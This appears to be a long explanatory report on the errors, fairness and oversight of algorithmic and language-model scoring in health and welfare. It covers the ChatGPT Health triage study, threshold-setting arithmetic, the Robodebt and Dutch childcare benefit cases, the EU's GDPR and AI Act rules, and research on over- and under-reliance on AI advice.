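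A model can treat demographic groups equally and still make harmful errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports on 960 responses from a health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, though the study was too small to rule out differences that would matter to patients. But the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. For example, it advised people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. A name-swap test would have missed these errors, which the study found because clinicians had decided in advance how urgent each case was.

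### Repeating and rewording

Asking a model the same question again tests the reliability of its answers. Pokharel and colleagues had two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, each rank real homeless households by vulnerability twice, using the households' answers to intake questionnaires. The correlation between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order. Each run compared a random 40% of the possible pairs, which may explain some of the difference between runs. The rankings also had little relation to the official vulnerability scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. Larger models may well do better, and a buyer can check this in an afternoon by running the same list twice.

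Reading the repeated answers can show why they differ. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025), a model assessed the same defendant twice. One answer rated the risk of reoffending as low because of the defendant's age and short record, while the other rated it as high, citing "young age and African-American demographics". In a test for *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), another small model was given a patient's gender and no medical facts. Some of its answers stated that women were at lower risk than men, and others stated the reverse.

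Rewording a prompt to test a model can give a misleading result if the cases also differ between wordings. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, new instructions at first seemed to turn the small advantage for Black names into a penalty of 0.32 points, because the applications with Black names in that part of the test were weaker. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01. In the test of ChatGPT Health, by contrast, changing the patient's story had a large effect. When family or friends played down the symptoms, the odds of a different recommendation in borderline cases were almost 12 times as high, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

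### Language models as judges

Some organisations use language models to judge, for example, whether a benefit claim is credible or whether another model's answer is good. Chehbouni and colleagues dispute four assumptions behind this practice: that a model can stand in for human judgement, that it is a capable evaluator, that it makes evaluation easy to scale, and that it is cheap.

The usual evidence for the first assumption is that the model's grades correlate with people's. In a widely used set of news summaries, human annotators rated each summary's fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Researchers who tested models on the same summaries had them use scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or pick the better of two summaries, and one team gave the model no definition of fluency. A correlation between such different tasks is weak evidence of what either one measures. It can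 also look higher than it should when the annotators were unsure of their ratings.

Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models often use a different definition of a criterion from the one in their instructions, and confuse one criterion with another, such as fluency with relevance. If this also happens with benefit claims, a model asked to grade credibility may favor claimants who write well. An office could test this by rewriting some claims in plainer or clumsier language, without changing the facts, and checking whether the grades change.

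### What case notes can add

One advantage of language models over scores built from administrative records is that they can use written notes. A billing code may show that a patient with diabetes missed an appointment, while a nurse's note records that he is sleeping in his car and has nowhere to keep his insulin. If the goal is to find people in need, the note is more useful than the code, but older statistical models cannot read it.

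Lee, Shang and colleagues measured this advantage in emergency triage by comparing several methods on two sets of hospital records. The table gives the share of patients for whom each method chose the recorded level of urgency.

| Method | Korean hospitals, levels set by expert review | Boston hospital, levels set by triage nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, without the patient's complaint | 45.4% | 58.6% |
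| XGBoost, without the patient's complaint | 35.1% | 59.3% |
| Small text model trained on past cases | 48.4% | 67.9% |
| Language model asked directly | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| Language model shown 40 similar past cases | 71.8% | 67.8% |

A language model without examples predicted the nurses' levels slightly less well than logistic regression, and the small text model matched the best result. The language model did clearly better than the other models only in Korea, where the expert levels probably reflect true urgency better and the test patients came from a different hospital than the examples. In both places it needed past cases to do well, so the hospital's own records still influenced its answers.

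The evidence from social services is weaker. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, predicted the best housing that 471 homeless clients of an outreach charity would reach. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was right for 61.2% of clients. A language model further trained on the charity's data was right for 70.2%. Adding summaries of case notes did not improve the model's accuracy (68.6%), but it reduced the average gap between groups in how often the model correctly identified each housing outcome, from 0.071 (the same as the random forest's) to 0.021.

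The result is promising, but the test was very small. The researchers set aside 15% of the clients, about 70 people, for testing, so the two versions of the language model differ by only one or two correct predictions. The gains also depended on the prompt and on further training. When the prompt highlighted a client's earlier housing, the most predictive fact, the largest gap for any group rose from 0.097 to 0.470. Without further training, the same model was right for only 30.8% of clients, even with the notes.

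The outcome was still a record of who got housing, and landlords have a long history of discrimination. If developers train a model to forecast placements, it can read in a case note that a woman is in danger on the street and use that fact only to estimate whether she will get a placement. To benefit fully from the notes, the charity would need to test the model against some cases in which experienced outreach workers had judged need directly.

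## Deciding what a score may trigger

The harm an error does depends on what the score triggers. If a benefits office uses a score to look for fraud, a false positive is a wrongful accusation, while a false negative is a loss spread too thinly across taxpayers for any of them to notice. If a hospital uses a score to offer extra care, a false negative withholds help from someone who is ill, while a false positive uses up a nurse's time. In child protection, either error can hurt a family, because a false positive leads to the investigation of blameless parents and a false negative leaves a child in danger.

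The action a score triggers matters as much as the setting. A high fraud score could prompt an officer to read a file more carefully, or it could stop someone's payments that week. The false positive rate is the same in both cases, but only stopping payments can leave an innocent person unable to pay the rent. An agency therefore needs a separate threshold for each action.

### Turning harms into a threshold

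Let p be the probability that a person has the outcome. Let C_FP be the harm of acting on someone who does not have it, and C_FN the harm of failing to act on someone who does, each measured against the correct decision. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected harm of p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the harms gives the rule:

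p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary phone call, the nurse should call everyone whose risk is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, the expected harm of calling (0.9 × 1) equals the expected harm of not calling (0.1 × 9). A fraud office that considers a wrongful accusation nine times as bad as an undetected overpayment should accuse only people whose risk is above 0.9.

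The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. A threshold of t implies that a missed case is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone chose that ratio. A court that detains everyone with a risk above 25% is treating a wrongful release as three times as bad as a needless detention. When a budget fixes the number of places, the rule also shows who is going without help that would be worth giving. If the last patient to get a place has a risk of 0.4 and the harms justify helping anyone above 0.1, that group is everyone with a risk between 0.1 and 0.4.

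The calculation assumes that the nurse's call always prevents the harm. If it does so for only half of the patients who need it, the loss from failing to call is 4.5 instead of 9, and the threshold rises to 1/5.5, or about 0.18.

It also assumes that p is the probability of the intended outcome, but a score usually estimates the probability of a record. Suppose the record misses 10% of true cases in group A and 40% in group B, at every level of risk, and includes no false cases. The true risk is then the score divided by the share of true cases recorded in that group.

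| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true cases missing from the record | 10% | 40% |
| True risk of someone with a score of 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Ratio of harms implied by that threshold | 8 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Score that corresponds to a true risk of 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The managers decided that a missed patient was nine times as bad as a wasted call, but for group B they in effect apply a ratio of five. A patient in group B with a true risk of 0.15 scores 0.09 and gets no call, although the expected harm is 1.35 without a call and 0.85 with one. When the action is a penalty, the same gap in the record benefits group B, because its members need a higher true risk to be penalised.

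Thresholds of 0.09 and 0.06 would restore a single standard, but the managers would have to know how much the record misses in each group, and the law may forbid them to treat the groups differently. A better record avoids both problems.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple average as its proxy, without machine learning. Australian law bases many benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals. The Department of Human Services divided each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference, and it demanded money from those who could not.

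Deanna Amato, who brought a test case against the scheme in 2019, had worked full-time for the first six months of a tax year and then claimed a student benefit. To see the effect of averaging, suppose someone in her position earned $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and nothing in the next 13. Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $200.

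| Per fortnight | While working | While studying |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | none | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | $100 |

The alleged overpayment is $400 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $5,200. A 10% recovery fee, which the system added automatically if the person never got in touch, brings the total to $5,720, although she owes nothing. The average gives the correct total income for the year but the wrong income for all 26 fortnights. These errors don't cancel out because she was on benefits only in the half of the year when the average was too high.

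Few recipients had the steady income that averaging assumes. An analysis for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, summarised on the policy site Austaxpolicy, looked at people who had earnings in a year when they received benefits. Income was stable over the year for less than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit. Among people whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it was over $200 a fortnight above or below their average.

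The department had matched tax data with benefit records for years without causing a scandal. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the older process. Matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, and could use legal powers to get wage details from employers. Under the new system, the department planned about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17 and left recipients to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs held several years earlier. A discrepancy that would once have been a reason for staff to make enquiries now became a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

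Glenn criticised the department's letters, website and treatment of vulnerable people, and noted that averaging overstated some debts. But he concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. That conclusion has the same weakness as testing a model on its own label, because the information available was the average, and a correct calculation from it could still produce a debt that did not exist.

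The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his investigation, and that another had misled officials at a second department who were preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The scheme continued until late 2019, shortly after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of it were unlawful.

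The government had by then asserted unlawful debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Beach, the Federal Court judge in the victims' class action, wrote that many deaths connected to the debts had been documented. The government cancelled the debts and refunded what it had collected. In June 2026 Beach approved a further $475 million in compensation, on top of about $112 million from an earlier settlement. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The simplest payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

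The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, it recommended that people have a clear way to seek a review, that departments explain the process in plain language, and that independent experts have access to the rules and algorithms. Expert access would probably have helped most, because anyone who knew how benefits worked could have found the fault in a one-line description of the method.

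### Fraud scores in the Netherlands and Britain

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should examine. The model learned from past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch national. An incorrect claim is a weak proxy for fraud, because parents also make incorrect claims when they forget a signature or misjudge next year's income.

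Officials wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud, and some families ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros. The algorithm selected files for review, while officials made the accusations and often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the algorithm too much of the blame by attributing the accusations to it, though it also points out that many decisions rested on incorrect data that parents could not challenge. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the result an unprecedented injustice and criticised ministers, civil servants, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the following month, and in 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

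The tax authority could have made a false positive far less harmful, without changing the model, by letting it trigger nothing worse than a phone call asking for the missing signature.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions also had trouble defining fraud in its data, because fraud requires intent, which is rarely clear from a benefits file. The department instead trained its model to predict whether a claim contained any inaccuracy. As Coston points out, this label combines deliberate fraud with honest mistakes. If 50 claims in every 1,000 contain an inaccuracy and 10 of those are fraudulent, a model that predicts the label perfectly will flag 40 claims with honest mistakes along with the 10 fraudulent ones. Coston cites investigations that found the system's error rates varied between groups, including by age and disability.

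Official figures released in 2024 showed that about two thirds of the housing benefit claims a related tool had flagged for review over three years were legitimate, so more than 200,000 people were investigated unnecessarily. By the threshold rule, a positive predictive value of one third is acceptable on average only if missing an incorrect claim is at least twice as bad as investigating a correct one. That may be true of a short check during which payments continue. It's much harder to believe if the claimant has to produce months of bank statements or loses money during the review. The department defended the tool by saying that a member of staff always makes the final decision.

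### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2021, Amsterdam set out to do better by building Smart Check, a model to identify welfare applications that needed a closer look. According to its public entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points, the city had analysed it for bias on characteristics such as age and nationality, and an employee would check the applications it flagged. Few places had been so careful, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that Rotterdam had never tested whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

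Testing showed that the first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged too many applicants who were not Dutch nationals, so the city revised it and tried it on live applications. In this pilot, the revised version erred more often against Dutch nationals and women, and the city abandoned the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by three news organisations.

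The label was whether a past application had required further investigation. This depended partly on what earlier officials had found suspicious, so the label was not a record of fraud, and adjusting the model to flag groups more evenly could not change that. But applicants in the pilot suffered much less than Robodebt's victims, because a flag led to a check by an employee and the city had committed to judging the results before going further.

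Although the project failed, Amsterdam deserves some credit for finding out that its model was not good enough while it was still easy to stop. The Australian government took more than four years to do the same.

### The case against predicting individual outcomes

Wang and colleagues doubt that more care of this kind would be enough. They object to what they call *predictive optimization*, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict an individual's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. The definition excludes Robodebt, which applied a hand-written rule to past income, and software that sends police to particular streets, which doesn't make decisions about individuals. The researchers found 47 examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight of the examples closely, including COMPAS, the Allegheny child-welfare tool and the health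 algorithm that predicted cost.

Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to those claims and argue that none has a purely technical fix. Three of them are that the proxy differs from the goal, that a good prediction does not reveal which action would help, and that groups with different base rates will have unequal errors. The other four concern what happens once a system leaves the developer's hands:

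- *The people differ from those in the training data.* Courts across the United States use a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, whose developers drew on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. A threshold that made sense for the original cases leads courts there to detain far too many people.
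- *Social outcomes are hard to predict.* A two-input model predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 inputs. Epic, a large health technology company, advertised a ranking accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An outside study found 0.63.
- *Appeals cost money.* People can contest a decision only if they can see their data, get an explanation and reach somebody with the power to change the result. Providing all this uses up much of the saving that justified the system.
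- *People respond to the score.* A proposed system for allocating kidneys would have ranked patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which gave them a reason to neglect their kidneys. This was one of the grounds for rejecting it.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of all seven problems in all eight systems. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why a new one is not harmful, instead of campaigners having to prove harm each time. In the abstract of a 2024 journal version, they instead write that the approach fails "on its own terms". The strength of the evidence varies considerably. For a life insurance tool, they rate the evidence for all seven problems as partial or circumstantial, which they attribute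 mainly to developers' secrecy and a shortage of research.

They ask for little justification from a travel agency that guesses who might want a holiday. They ask for more when the decision is more severe, when people cannot go elsewhere, or when the decision imposes a burden such as detention. As alternatives, they suggest simple eligibility categories, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or supplying enough of the resource that nobody has to ration it.

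### The reply that officials err too

Without a score, an official still has to decide. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and that officials don't have to state their goals, even vaguely. A caseworker who judges parents by the state of their kitchen is also using a proxy, and nobody can remove it or vary it to see whether the decision changes, as they could with an input to a model.

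Kleinberg and colleagues developed this reply in 2018, arguing that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect because a developer has to specify the outcome and the inputs, while people may hide their reasons or not know them. The cost-based health algorithm supports their point, since researchers could trace its fault to a specific label, but they could do so only because they had data that outsiders rarely see.

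In another study that year, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated the effects of judges' errors by simulating bail decisions in New York City with a model that predicted whether defendants would miss court. Ranking defendants by the model's predictions could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. They compared lenient with strict judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Even if the true gains were half as large, thousands of people would be in jail because of judges' mistakes.

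These results are a strong reason not to treat unaided judgement as the safe option, but a weaker defence of any particular score. Wang and colleagues cite research in which simple formulas that officials can work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks, so a complex model and a judge's intuition aren't the only options. Prediction also narrows the options people consider. If a defendant is likely to miss court, helping them get there may work better than jail, but a risk score doesn't compare the two.

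Kleinberg and colleagues argued that some policy decisions require only a prediction, like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since carrying one has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across a real policy problem of this type. Deciding which patients can safely wait for a place in the care programme comes fairly close.

A faulty score can also harm more people than a harsh official, whose decisions affect only one caseload and may strike colleagues or appeal bodies as unusual. The score treats everyone the same way, so no decision stands out. Robodebt expanded from thousands of reviews a year to hundreds of thousands before anyone had settled whether averaging was lawful.

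The burden of proof that Wang and colleagues propose is most convincing where a score would let an agency penalise many more people than before. It is less convincing for a care programme with 150 places, because someone will choose 150 patients with or without a score. The developer should have to show that the score selects patients better than the current method, judged by the intended outcome and not just by the label. If the developer had to remove all seven flaws first, the programme would keep using its current method, which nobody had tested.

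### What European law requires

The European Union regulates the step from score to decision mainly by requiring human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

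On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, after a bank had received a woman's score and refused her a loan. The ruling largely closed a gap that the word "solely" seemed to leave in Article 22, since a company that only calculates scores could argue that it decides nothing, and its customer could argue that an employee makes the decision.

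The ruling gives more weight to how decisions are made in practice than to who is formally responsible for them. If a lender almost always refuses people with low scores, the agency that produced the scores cannot avoid Article 22 by pointing to the employee who signs the refusal letter. The case concerned credit, and courts still have to decide how far its reasoning applies to a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a flag.

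Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, emergency triage and decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

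As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. That list covers all the examples above. For high-risk systems built into products, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to the industry association Leaseurope. A European welfare office that buys a fraud score today has duties under the GDPR but none yet under Article 14.

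Human oversight cannot correct a badly chosen outcome if the overseer sees only the score. Article 10 of the Act deals with that problem more directly by requiring developers of high-risk systems to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent. The maker of a fraud score, for example, would have to write down that "inaccurate claim" stands in for fraud. The amendment delayed this duty to the same dates.

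Articles 10 and 14 of the AI Act would probably not cover a European Robodebt, because the Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. Dividing a yearly income by 26 is such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so it would apply to a debt notice that a computer calculated and sent without anyone checking it.

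## Telling over-reliance from under-reliance

A person who checks a score can improve on it only by accepting its good recommendations and rejecting its bad ones. *Over-reliance* means following a system's advice when one's own judgement would have served the goal better, and *under-reliance* means rejecting advice that would have served it better. A nurse over-relies if she sends a sick patient home because the system rated him "low risk", although she had concluded from her own examination that he should stay. She under-relies if she ignores a correct sepsis warning.

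Researchers knew about both failures long before today's AI. They described over-reliance in aviation in the late 1980s. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues used the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

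### Counting from a first judgement

Agreement with a system is a poor measure of reliance, because a person may have reached the same view without the system's advice. Researchers therefore usually record a person's first judgement, show the advice, and then record the final decision. If the first judgement and the advice differ and one of them is right, there are four possible results, depending on which is right and which the person chooses.

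| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own judgement | Under-reliance |

Suppose a nurse and a tool disagree about 100 patients, and the tool is right in 60 cases and the nurse in the other 40. If she switches to the tool's answer in 45 of the 60 cases where it is right, she under-relies on it 15 times. If she keeps her own answer in 30 of the 40 cases where it is wrong, she over-relies on it 10 times. She makes the right choice 75% of the time in both groups of cases.

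*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 10 of which used this approach. Another 10 used an older method that compares only the advice with the final decision. Under that method, a nurse who makes the same mistake as the tool before seeing its advice counts as over-relying, even though the advice changed nothing.

### Following advice in the wrong cases

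Someone can follow advice exactly as often as they should and still follow it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure this separately from relying too much or too little. They define the *reliance level* as the probability that a person goes with the advice when it differs from their own judgement:

γ = Pr[a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H]

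Here a is the final decision, y_AI the advice and y_H the person's own judgement. The method then compares four scores, which could be numbers of correct decisions:

- R∅ is the better of two simple policies, always following the advice and never following it.
- R is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the better choice in each case.
- Rᵐ is the best score anyone could expect at the person's actual reliance level.
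- B is the person's actual score.

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R∅)

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R∅)

*Discrimination* here means telling good advice from bad. In an invented example, two nurses, Ana and Ben, each disagree with a tool about 100 patients. For the 60 patients with complete records, the tool is right 80% of the time. For the other 40, who have told the nurse something that isn't in their records, it is right only 25% of the time. Always following the tool gives 58 correct decisions, and never following it gives 42. Following it only when the records are complete gives 78, so the ideal reliance level is 60%.

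Ana follows the tool for all 60 patients with complete records and 20 of the others. Ben follows it for 40 patients with complete records and 20 of the others.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 80% | 60% |
| Best expected score at that level (Rᵐ) | 68 | 78 |
| Actual score (B) | 68 | 56 |
| Reliance loss | 0.5 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 1.1 |

Ana over-relies on the tool and Ben's level of reliance is perfect, but Ben makes more mistakes. He would have done slightly better by always following the tool. A warning not to trust the tool too much might help Ana, but Ben needs to learn which patients the tool gets wrong.

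Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on its advice. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the advice too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the advice on the wrong questions. In their main calculation, Guo and colleagues assume that every right answer can be known in advance, which sets the ideal too high and probably exaggerates the loss, though a more cautious version supported the same conclusions.

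### Who decides that the advice was right?

All these measures require marking each piece of advice right or wrong, which researchers usually do by checking it against a record. Another experiment in the reanalysis asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. If a participant predicted no re-arrest because they suspected that a defendant's high score reflected heavy policing, they would have been marked wrong whenever police did make an arrest, regardless of what the defendant had done.

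Suppose the care programme's tool advises against giving places to ten patients, and a nurse enrols them anyway. Eight of the ten have low spending over the next year, so the tool was right about eight, judged by spending. Doctors then review the same ten files against the programme's goal of meeting medical need and decide that the tool was right about only four.

| The nurse's ten overrides | Judged by spending | Judged by need |
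|---|---|---|
| Tool right (under-reliance) | 8 | 4 |
| Tool wrong (correct override) | 2 | 6 |

A manager who sees only the spending figures would probably tell the nurse to trust the tool more. The review suggests that the manager should ask the nurse what she noticed about the six patients.

This kind of error tends to favour the tool, which was trained on the same incomplete spending records. When the tool and the record both miss a patient's illness, an override looks like a mistake and following the tool looks like good judgement. The record therefore overstates under-reliance and hides over-reliance. The nurse's help can add to the problem if it keeps an enrolled patient out of hospital, because the low bill that follows makes the tool's advice against enrolment look right.

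An agency that wants to know how well its staff use a score should have experts review a sample of cases against the moral goal. The sample should include decisions that followed the tool as well as overrides, since over-reliance can occur only where staff followed it. Reviewers should not see the score or the original decision, because either could sway them. They will still make mistakes, but theirs are less likely to match the tool's.

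### Different harms

When staff rely too much on a system, a single fault in it can affect everyone it scores. If 50 hospitals use a model that overlooks a certain kind of patient, and nurses in all of them defer to it, all 50 will overlook those patients. Over-reliance also makes it unclear who is responsible, because the nurse can say she followed the tool and the developer can say the nurse made the decision.

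When staff under-rely on a model, they ignore correct warnings and fall back on their own inconsistent judgement, so a patient's care may depend on who is on duty. Their mistakes are more scattered than those caused by over-reliance, so the same people are less likely to be harmed every time, but correcting one model can't fix them all.

Over-reliance and under-reliance can each produce false positives or false negatives, so an agency should count the two kinds of error separately and weigh them by the same harms it used to set the threshold.

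Uneven reliance can also bias decisions against a group when the score itself is unbiased, a danger that Green and Chen raised in 2019. Suppose a fraud score wrongly flags 40 people in each of two groups. Officers clear 20 of them in group A but only 4 in group B, because they trust the score more when it flags someone in group B. As a result, 20 innocent people in group A and 36 in group B face an accusation.

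### Advice that sounds sure

Many systems display their confidence, which ought to help people decide when to follow them. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, saw a simulated AI's answer with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles its confidence was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. On seven this was reversed, and on the other five its confidence was medium.

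| | Confidence matched | Confidence reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

*Automation bias* here is the ratio of how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice to how often they kept it. *Conservatism bias* is the ratio of how often people rejected right advice to how often they accepted it. A value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the correct response. When confidence was reversed, people still kept their right answers more often than they gave them up, but they rejected right advice far more often than they accepted it. Misplaced doubt therefore contributed more to under-reliance than misplaced confidence did to over-reliance.

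The 20-point gain is probably close to the most that confidence labels can produce, because the matched labels separated right from wrong answers perfectly. A real system, even a well-calibrated one, will be wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Fregosi and colleagues also used different puzzles for matched and reversed confidence, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap.

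People are bad at noticing when an AI's confidence is misplaced. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI recognised the problem. The group as a whole misused the AI's advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for a group whose AI had well-calibrated confidence.

Even a well-calibrated score can create the same trap if staff read a confident prediction of low spending as a sign of good health.

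### Clinicians who ignored good advice

Experts can be much harder to influence than their agreement with a system suggests. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) compares four medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. The paper reports 330 clinicians in total, but the four groups it describes add up to 314.

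| | Endoscopy videos | Spine X-rays | Heart traces | Knee MRI scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Accuracy of the AI | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Bias towards own judgement | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |

The last row measures the same thing as conservatism bias in the puzzle experiment. The radiologists who read knee scans agreed with the AI 71% of the time, nearly as often as the orthopaedists who read spine X-rays. But in most of those cases they had already reached the same view, and they rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted it.

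Campagner and colleagues suggest an information campaign to make these radiologists more aware of what the technology can do, but that may not help much. The radiologists were right 79% of the time without advice, so always following the AI would have raised their accuracy by only one percentage point. Like Ben, they mainly needed to know which advice to follow.

### A model that saw dengue everywhere

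Skewed training data can cause people to absorb a model's bias even while they reject its advice. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 people to decide from lists of symptoms whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions stressed that dengue is very rare in Europe. The researchers wanted to see how a skewed model would interact with *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is.

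Each participant judged 60 patients with the help of a model trained on equal numbers of the three diseases, and 60 with the help of one trained mostly on dengue. Both models gave correct advice in half of the cases. When participants were wrong at first and the advice was correct, they switched 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% of the time with the dengue-heavy one. When they were right at first and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% of the time with the dengue-heavy one.

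Even so, advice from the dengue-heavy model roughly doubled the odds that participants would settle on dengue rather than a cold, compared with advice from the balanced model. As they worked through cases with the dengue-heavy model, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice on a case. Counting how often participants accepted or rejected advice would miss this change, because that method assumes the system has not influenced their first judgement.

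The low figure of 12% needs some caution because the researchers selected cases for the dengue-heavy model that included an unusually large number of dengue diagnoses. A participant who doubted a correct dengue diagnosis because the disease is very rare would have been marked as under-relying, even though the same doubt would have been good judgement in a European clinic.

### Adjusting to a person's trust

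The same person can over-rely and under-rely on an AI within an hour. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people 30 problems with advice from a simulated AI. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times.

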